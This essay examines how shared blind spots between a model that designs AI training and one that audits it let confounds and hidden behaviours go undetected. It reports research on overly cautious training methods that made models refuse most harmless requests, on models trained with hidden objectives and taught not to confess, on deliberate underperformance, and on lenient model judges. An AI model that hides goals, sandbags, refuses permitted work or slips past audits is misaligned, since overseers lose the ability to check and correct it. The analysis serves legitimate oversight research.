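*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares ways to correct a classifier that relies on a confound. All but one of them need a label showing which examples contain the confound. Membership in a group could serve as that label, even before the group has a name.

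None of this would have revealed during training that the coin's position mattered. The agents would first have to fail on levels where the coin is in a different place. Testing them on levels that vary as much as possible would help, but the level generator limits what can vary.

### Estimating what two lists miss

Even if a designer can't find the missing factors, it would help to know how many there are. Ecologists have a similar problem when they can't count every animal in a forest, and they use a method called capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population.

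For lists of factors, suppose one list has n₁ items, the other has n₂, and m items appear on both. The second list contains a share m/n₁ of the first. If it contains the same share of all N factors, then n₂/N = m/n₁, which gives

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

In the earlier example of the four groups, a designer named 18 factors and a model named 16, with 12 in common. The formula gives 18 × 16 / 12 = 24 factors in all. The two lists contain 22 between them, so the formula implies that two are missing from both. Two missing factors make the covariance between the lists' misses zero, because the formula assumes that the lists have no shared blind spot. It therefore can't be used to find out whether they have one.

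Salience can make the result badly wrong. Suppose there are 20 obvious factors, which each list names with probability 0.8, and 40 obscure ones, which each list names with probability 0.05. On average, the lists would look like this:

| | Obvious factors | Obscure factors | All factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| On each list | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| On both lists | 12.8 | 0.1 | 12.9 |
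| On neither list | 0.8 | 36.1 | 36.9 |

The estimate is 18 × 18 / 12.9, or about 25. The two lists already contain about 23 factors, so the designer would think that only two were missing, when about 37 are. The overlap is large because both lists contain mostly obvious factors, but the formula gives a total that would be right only if the lists contained most factors of every kind.

People who count patients and victims have the same difficulty. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* explains that lists become positively dependent when some people are more likely than others to appear on any of them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that positive dependence leads to undercounts and recommends using at least three sources, though only one of the studies it reviewed had three.

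### Better estimates from more lists

One remedy is to estimate obvious and obscure factors separately. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) shows that two lists only need to be independent among similar items, provided researchers can measure what makes the items similar. With this method, the average counts in the example give the correct totals of 20 obvious factors (16 × 16 / 12.8) and 40 obscure ones (2 × 2 / 0.1).

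An average overlap of 0.1 obscure factors means that the two lists would have none in common about 90% of the time, and the formula would then divide by zero. A designer would also need a measure of obscurity, such as how often papers mention a factor.

Using more lists is more practical, since a language model can write a new one in seconds. If S is the number of different factors on all the lists, f₁ the number that appear on exactly one list and f₂ the number that appear on exactly two, a common estimate of the total is

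$$S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If many factors have appeared on only one list, many more probably haven't appeared on any. In the example with 60 factors, three lists would typically give an estimated total of about 29, but 20 lists would give about 61. By the twentieth list, most of the obscure factors have appeared at least once, and their counts show how rare they are.

Software testers use related methods to estimate how many bugs remain. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find and how good testers are at finding them.

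These estimates cover only factors that the proposers might name. If the environment also had 40 factors that no proposer could list, the 20 lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 61, but the true number would be 100. Spangher and colleagues used this kind of estimate to count short instructions that might improve a prompt. They note that it tends to be too low and covers only what their own sampling methods could eventually produce.

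Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a similar method to nine models, several of which were already old. They asked each model 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and 3,000 times for 50 diseases. They checked the answers against reference sources and used the ones that rarely came up to estimate how many more would appear if they kept asking for a hundred times as long. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems out of an estimated 1,189, and Gemini 1.5 Flash named 100 out of an estimated 515. Li and colleagues say that models typically revealed 20–50% of what they knew, although the paper lists shares from 19% to 100%.

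The 100% figure is for Qwen2.5-7B, which named 763 diseases and, according to the estimate, had no more to add. The reference list contained 11,872. A designer who saw a similar result for confounds might think the list was complete when the model had only run out of answers.

More complicated statistics don't solve this problem. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) explains that every such method depends on an assumption the lists can't test. Two methods can fit the same lists equally well and give totals arbitrarily far apart. The paper advises against publishing any estimate without an assumption that suits the data.

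For confounds, it is safest to treat the estimated number of missing factors as a minimum. A high estimate gives the designer a good reason to keep looking, but the designer learns very little from a low one.

### Planting confounds

A designer can also test proposers directly by building environments with known confounds. The designer deliberately ties a feature to the goal, gives the environment to a person or a model, and records whether they name that feature.

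*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), a software security study, provides a model for such tests. It tested language models on files that contained a known number of vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files that had one each, but only 44% in files that had five. With nine per file, models typically found three or four. These models are old now, but the result is a reason to plant several confounds at once, since a proposer that finds the first one may stop looking.

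This test can overstate a model's coverage because the person who plants the confounds has to think of them. Suppose that person names obvious and obscure factors with the same probabilities as in the earlier example. On average, they would plant 16 obvious confounds and 2 obscure ones. A model with the same probabilities would name 12.9 of these 18, or 72%. But it would name only 18 of all 60 factors, so its real coverage would be 30%.

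A program could randomly choose which of the variables in the environment's code to tie to the goal. The choice would then not depend on a preference for obvious factors by whoever plants the factor, but it would still be limited to factors the code includes.

### Confounds discovered later

When researchers plant confounds to test a model, they can only plant ones they can imagine. They can avoid this limit by using confounds that were discovered after the model's training data ends. They would give the model, without internet access, a description of the system as it was before the discovery and check whether the confound appears on its list.

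*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports two biases in reward models that could serve as test cases. One is a preference for answers in certain positions, and the other is a preference for or against the writing style of particular language models. The second is a better test for an older model, because researchers had already reported position bias in language models in 2024, and a proposer could guess that reward models have it too.

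This kind of test also comes closer to measuring a shared blind spot, because designers had missed the confound at the time. In the example with 60 factors, a designer's list leaves out 42 on average. A model with the same probabilities would name about 5 of those 42, or 12%, compared with 72% of the factors the designer had named. If the model's misses were independent of the designer's, the two percentages would be equal, so the gap between them shows how far the misses are from independent.

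The real figure would probably be too favourable because researchers are more likely to discover the less obscure missing confounds, and some will never be discovered. There are also few cases to test, and each one stops being useful once a new model has trained on the paper that reported it. Whoever writes the description also knows the answer and might accidentally draw attention to the relevant detail.

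Grading can also be difficult. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find publicly fixed security bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos. The agents had no internet access but received the right files. They most often failed by settling too early on another plausible bug in the same file. An automatic checker accepted some of these alternatives, so the researchers had to compare the answers with the public fixes by hand. Similarly, a model tested on whether it can find a known confound could name a different real one.

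### The paired-error audit

A designer who already has a set of cases with known answers can count shared misses directly, as in the hospital audit that Amoei and colleagues proposed in October 2026. There, a reference diagnosis shows who was right in each case. Their invented example of 1,000 cases breaks down like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
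| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

The 1.5% rate of shared errors (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%) is about twice the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent, and the excess is unlikely to be chance. The model is still right in 80 of the 95 cases the clinicians got wrong, or 84%, compared with 92.5% under independence. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1. In the diagnosis data from Zöller and colleagues, one physician and the best model were both wrong only 1.4 times as often as expected, yet the correlation was about 0.3. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation can double the rate of joint errors. A limit such as the one Amoei and colleagues suggest, 1.2 times the expected rate, is therefore much stricter for accurate pairs than for inaccurate ones.

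The example also shows why the reference diagnosis matters. Without it, a hospital that knew only about the errors one side had caught could use capture-recapture to estimate how many errors both sides had missed. It would multiply the 60 cases that only the clinician got right by the 80 that only the model got right, then divide by the 845 that both got right. This gives an estimate of about 6 shared errors, when there are 15.

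Amoei and colleagues recommend calculating the results separately for different kinds of cases. A hospital could then use the model only where its errors rarely coincide with the clinicians', and set a stricter limit for cases where a mistake could cause serious harm. They also recommend repeating the audit after every major update, because a model can become more accurate overall while more of its remaining errors fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. They know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

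For training environments, each case would be a confirmed confound, and the audit would record whether the designer and the model had each listed it beforehand. A team could start by saving both lists before training and checking them whenever an agent turns out to have learned the wrong goal. The record would grow slowly and would never include a confound that nobody noticed.

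## What happens when one model designs the training and audits it?

A developer can use one language model both to choose which factors to vary during training and to look for wrongly learned behaviour afterwards. If the model overlooked the coin's position when planning CoinRun's levels, the audit is the last chance to catch the mistake. But if it has the same ideas during the audit, it will test the agent on new layouts, enemies and backgrounds without moving the coin, and the agent will pass.

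### How much a clean audit proves

In the earlier example with eight easy factors and two hard ones, each proposer's average miss rate is 0.22 and the joint miss rate is 0.164. If one proposer designs the training and another with the same difficulties audits it, the probability that the audit misses a factor, given that the design missed it, is

$$P(\text{audit misses}\mid\text{design missed})=\frac{0.164}{0.22}\approx 0.75$$

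An auditor whose misses were independent of the design's would miss only 22% of the factors the design missed. The actual auditor misses more because the design has already dealt with most of the easy factors. About 82% of those that remain are hard, and they are hard for the auditor too.

A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has learned one confound that the design missed. Suppose also that the audit detects any confound it thinks to test and never raises a false alarm. The table compares three auditors who all miss 22% of factors on average:

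| Auditor | Share missed of what the design missed | Chance that a confound remains after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the same two factors hard | 0.75 | 43% |
| Misses factors independently of the design | 0.22 | 18% |
| Finds two different factors hard | 0.09 | 8% |

Repeating the audit reduces the number of missed problems only slowly. Ten audits by the same model, each in a fresh conversation, would together still miss about 29% of the problems the model missed in the design, which is more than a single independent audit would miss.

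The figure of 0.75 is specific to the example, where the correlation between the two proposers' misses is 0.67. In the diagnosis data from Zöller and colleagues, the correlation between a physician's misses and the best model's was about 0.3. With that correlation and the same miss rates, the auditor would miss about 45% of what the design missed. A model probably has more in common with itself than with a physician, so the figure for one model in both roles could be higher. But an auditor can watch the trained agent, which the designer could not. If the agent runs past a coin in an unusual level, the auditor has a clue even if it never suspected that the coin's position mattered.

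The same problem can affect a whole body of safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe to deploy. It argues that the agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong verdict even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. In its example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave.

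An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds if its theory is right. Ten independent papers would lower the probability to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a wrong theory, and that all ten would then look reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The probability would then be about 9%, and more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

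Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to come from the agents' shared weights and training data, from biases common among human reviewers, and from shared research methods. A developer could simplify the correlations by asking an agent to pick out a few key papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Human research has correlated errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue, without experimental evidence, that automated research would be worse. One reason is that they expect agents to make some mistakes that people wouldn't. Such differences help when two proposers write separate lists, but they can be a disadvantage in review. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A person writing the test would probably avoid that name without thinking about it, but might not think to check for it in someone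 else's work.

### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An auditor must also recognise mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models judge models similar to themselves more leniently.

They first needed a measure of similarity that accuracy doesn't inflate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so they will appear to agree a lot. The researchers therefore calculated

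$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. The agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is calculated for two hypothetical models that are as accurate as the real ones but unrelated, with their wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and higher scores mean the models make more of the same mistakes. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers don't count as disagreeing completely.

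Error consistency, an older metric, measures only whether two models are wrong on the same questions, not whether they give the same wrong answers. It is more relevant to a list of factors, because a factor can be omitted in only one way.

Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Similar models also tended to be more accurate, but after adjusting for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

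A judge without an answer key tends to accept mistakes it would have made itself, so even a good test may not help in an audit. A model could judge an agent successful for running to the end of a level if the model also treats reaching the end as the goal of the game.

Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and it did not clearly disappear in models with a different architecture.

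Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a simpler measure, which makes it more credible. They also criticize such measures for treating all wrong answers alike. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth, and accurate models may prefer those for good reasons. Harder questions could also produce shared mistakes, although Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on them. The coding study by Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so the trend may not hold outside multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only that format and showed a correlation, not a cause. The models in these comparisons are also several generations old.

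Some audits treat agreement among models as the truth. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AuditDM to find weaknesses in models that answer questions about images. AuditDM writes questions and alters images, and is rewarded when the tested model's answer differs from that of a group of reference models. The researchers assume that a question makes sense if the reference models agree on an answer, and that the tested model is rarely right when all the reference models are wrong.

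This worked well for finding differences. In 20,000 attempts, AuditDM exposed a genuine error 91.1% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the same system without the special training. It also found tasks, such as counting and recognising colours, where a model with 28 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion. Training on its examples raised the smaller model's score from 76.0 to 85.3 on a test about diagrams that had its own answer key.

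AuditDM gets no reward when the tested model and the reference models all make the same mistake, so its training steers it away from shared errors. The reference models came from three families, two of which also supplied the models under test. To confirm the errors, Liu and colleagues used answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and people rechecked the cases where the two disagreed. That check would also have missed any mistake the two models shared. In a separate check of their assumptions, Liu and colleagues found that 81.3% of cases were real failures by the tested model, 11.5% involved ambiguous questions, and 7.2% involved unanswerable ones.

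In CoinRun, agents trained on the original levels would all run to the right, so an auditor that looked only for disagreement among them would find none.

### Claude models in nearly every role

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closest to the situation in this section's title. They built a system that tries to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests, known as jailbreaks. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work:

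| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Survey earlier research | Four agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Propose and program training methods | Five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Check the code for rule-breaking before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Invent scenarios for the behavioural audit and score the results | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Confirm suspected cheating afterwards | Claude Opus 4.8 |

Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to improve their next proposals. People had built and checked the benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.

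The proposals were very alike. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The agents read the same survey, shared their results and could copy each other's code, so the similarity doesn't show that they could think of nothing else. They also changed approach when something else worked better, so some of the narrowing was sensible.

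Starting from human ideas did not keep the search broad. In one test on jailbreaks, each of the five agents on some teams started from a different idea from human researchers. These teams' early proposals were as varied as if they had used about 3.7 approaches equally often, but their advantage over the other teams disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all the teams' proposals were only as varied as if they had used about 1.3 approaches. People and agents could also arrive at the same idea separately. For deception, the best human proposal and the best automated one both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure.

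The researchers then tried accepting a method only if a Claude model rated it as surprising enough. This raised the winning method's novelty from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, well above the human ideas. On the benchmarks, the novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones. In the behavioural audit, the novel method for power-seeking was much safer, but the one for sycophancy was worse and barely improved on the untrained model. So an audit can be useful even when the same family of models designed the training, since a Claude auditor found a weakness in a Claude-designed method that the benchmarks had missed.

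There is also good evidence that the improvements were real. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents didn't know about. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The best automated methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers worked on. But each person had up to eight hours per idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the system could pick the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

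The hidden benchmarks were also limited in purpose, since the researchers chose each one to test the same underlying problem in a new setting. The hidden benchmark for deception, for example, wasn't meant to test whether a method that stops a model from lying under pressure also stops it from lying on instruction. The audits were similarly limited, because the auditor was told which problem to look for in each behaviour and then invented new scenarios for it. It could find unexpected forms of sycophancy, but it wasn't told to look for side effects that nobody had named.

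A further experiment shows that the process can fail badly without varied tests. When the agents could see scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the gain was evidently specific to the first. Results for jailbreaks were similar, and some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. In one case, the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell to 6%. Chen and colleagues caught this because they had included harmless requests in the tests.

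The researchers say the system's main limit is that it has nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Some failures lack one because they are new, and others because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. That could help with failures that follow a pattern, but this model too would learn only from failures that someone had noticed.

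The final experiment used behavioural audits instead of public benchmarks for scoring. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The audit was also the target, so a high score shows that the data improved the ten behaviours the audit measured but is weaker evidence about anything else.

### Audits tend to find what they look for

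Researchers can plant a problem in a model to measure how often auditors find it without being told what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. One model favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally.

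An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the model being audited to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22.2%.

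One of the other tools was Petri, an auditing program that Chen and colleagues also used. Petri expanded 106 standard instructions into conversations with the target, and the agent could read summaries of the 50 most worrying ones. Having this tool lowered the agent's success rate slightly, to 30.9%. The standard instructions mostly concerned dramatic situations such as opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own. In half of those runs, they used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

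The summaries did help with some behaviours. Agents that read them found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But those agents found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries. A list from one model can evidently narrow another model's search, as it can a person's.

The agents sometimes reached the wrong diagnosis even when they had good evidence. Some summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the hidden behaviour, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, a far more familiar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard.

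The most useful tools got ideas from the target model itself. When the target was a model that flattered Anthropic researchers, one tool had it write messages as if it were the user. Many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent didn't need to guess in advance that the user's employer mattered. It compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

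These success rates may not carry over to confounds. Like planted confounds, the 14 behaviours were all behaviours people could imagine. The researchers also trained each one in directly, which could make it easier to find than one that emerged by accident. The experiment didn't compare auditors from different developers, so we can't tell whether a Claude auditor is worse at finding what a Claude designer missed than another developer's model would be.

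In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had a tool audit its own design. The tool uses language models for the kind of hazard analysis that Qi and colleagues tested. The researchers first used the same method to analyse this kind of tool and derived 29 principles from the hazards they found. Eight of the principles, such as keeping a record of every request, concern the system around the model. They then ran the tool on a description of itself and checked whether its analysis mentioned hazards that matched the principles.

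With two Claude models, the analysis matched all eight principles about the machinery and 18 of the other 21. With two older GPT models, it matched three of the eight and 12 of the 21. A capable model can clearly analyse the tool it runs in, but we can learn little from these scores about what the analysis left out. The prompt contained all 29 principles. Removing them did not lower the older models' scores for the machinery, but that comparison didn't include the Claude pair. The matching also relied on keywords, so longer text was more likely to match. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any parts, the older models' score rose from three to eight out of eight.

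No human expert scored the analyses, and Tetteh and colleagues call such scoring the most important missing check. Even a perfect score would show only that the tool can find hazards already on its makers' list. If the original analysis missed a hazard, the later one could miss it too and still match every principle.

### Shared errors and a shared miss

These studies show that models make many of the same mistakes, that judges favour models like themselves, and that automated researchers converge on similar methods. None of them documents a confound that a model missed both when designing the training and when auditing it. The automated researchers' failures with a single benchmark come closest, because the problem didn't show in the score they were trying to raise. But other benchmarks exposed it, and the experiment doesn't show whether a Claude auditor would have noticed it.

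The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the danger is small. If the model misses a confound in both the design and the audit, nobody learns of it until the system fails or someone else tests it.

An experiment could test directly for shared blind spots. A program could plant random confounds in many environments, as suggested earlier, and a model could decide what to vary in each. Researchers would collect the confounds the model missed and give the trained agents to several auditors, including the same model, a model from another developer and a person. If the numbers from the ten-factor example hold, then out of 20 missed confounds, the same model would miss about 15 in the audit and an independent auditor would miss about four. That difference is large enough to detect in a small study.

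### What could make an audit more independent

Using a different model for the audit is the easiest change, though the coding study by Nogueira and colleagues suggests that it would remove only part of the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two had made fewer of the same mistakes. So a dissimilar model is probably a better auditor.

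Using a different kind of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to put more effort into their answers. The errors of a second decision model, from another company, correlated with the language models' errors in six of seven comparisons. The data could not show whether the overlap came from shared training or from other causes, such as unclear scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters.

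Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement have better direct support. Benchmarks with fixed answers exposed the methods that had learned only one test, and an auditor's opinion could not have changed the scores. But someone still has to choose what to measure and how large a change counts as a problem. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly damaged one of three general abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but each drop was small enough for the method to pass. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, so the methods probably did make models worse at following instructions.

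Software can also make a model's search more systematic. Tetteh and colleagues' tool creates a blank entry for each way each action could be unsafe, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. A similar tool could list every variable in a training environment and have the model check whether each one always coincides with the reward. The model would then have to consider the coin's position, provided the code stores it as a variable. If the position is only implied by a rule for building levels, the tool could miss it. Tetteh and colleagues' tool has a similar weakness, because a model first proposes which parts of the system to examine.

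If people listed possible confounds before seeing the model's work, its suggestions would not influence their list. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study were training methods, not lists of confounds, and the agents used them as starting points. The search soon lost the variety those ideas brought, so a developer might do better to save the human list for the audit and not show it to the designing model.

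Outside evaluators could bring different assumptions as well as different incentives. The nearest evidence comes from exercises in which human teams look for planted behaviour without knowing what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In another, teams that could only interact with the models from outside failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. Neither exercise compared outsiders with the people who had designed the training, but together they suggest that an evaluator's access matters. An outside evaluator who audits with the developer's own model is likely to miss much of what that model missed when designing the training.
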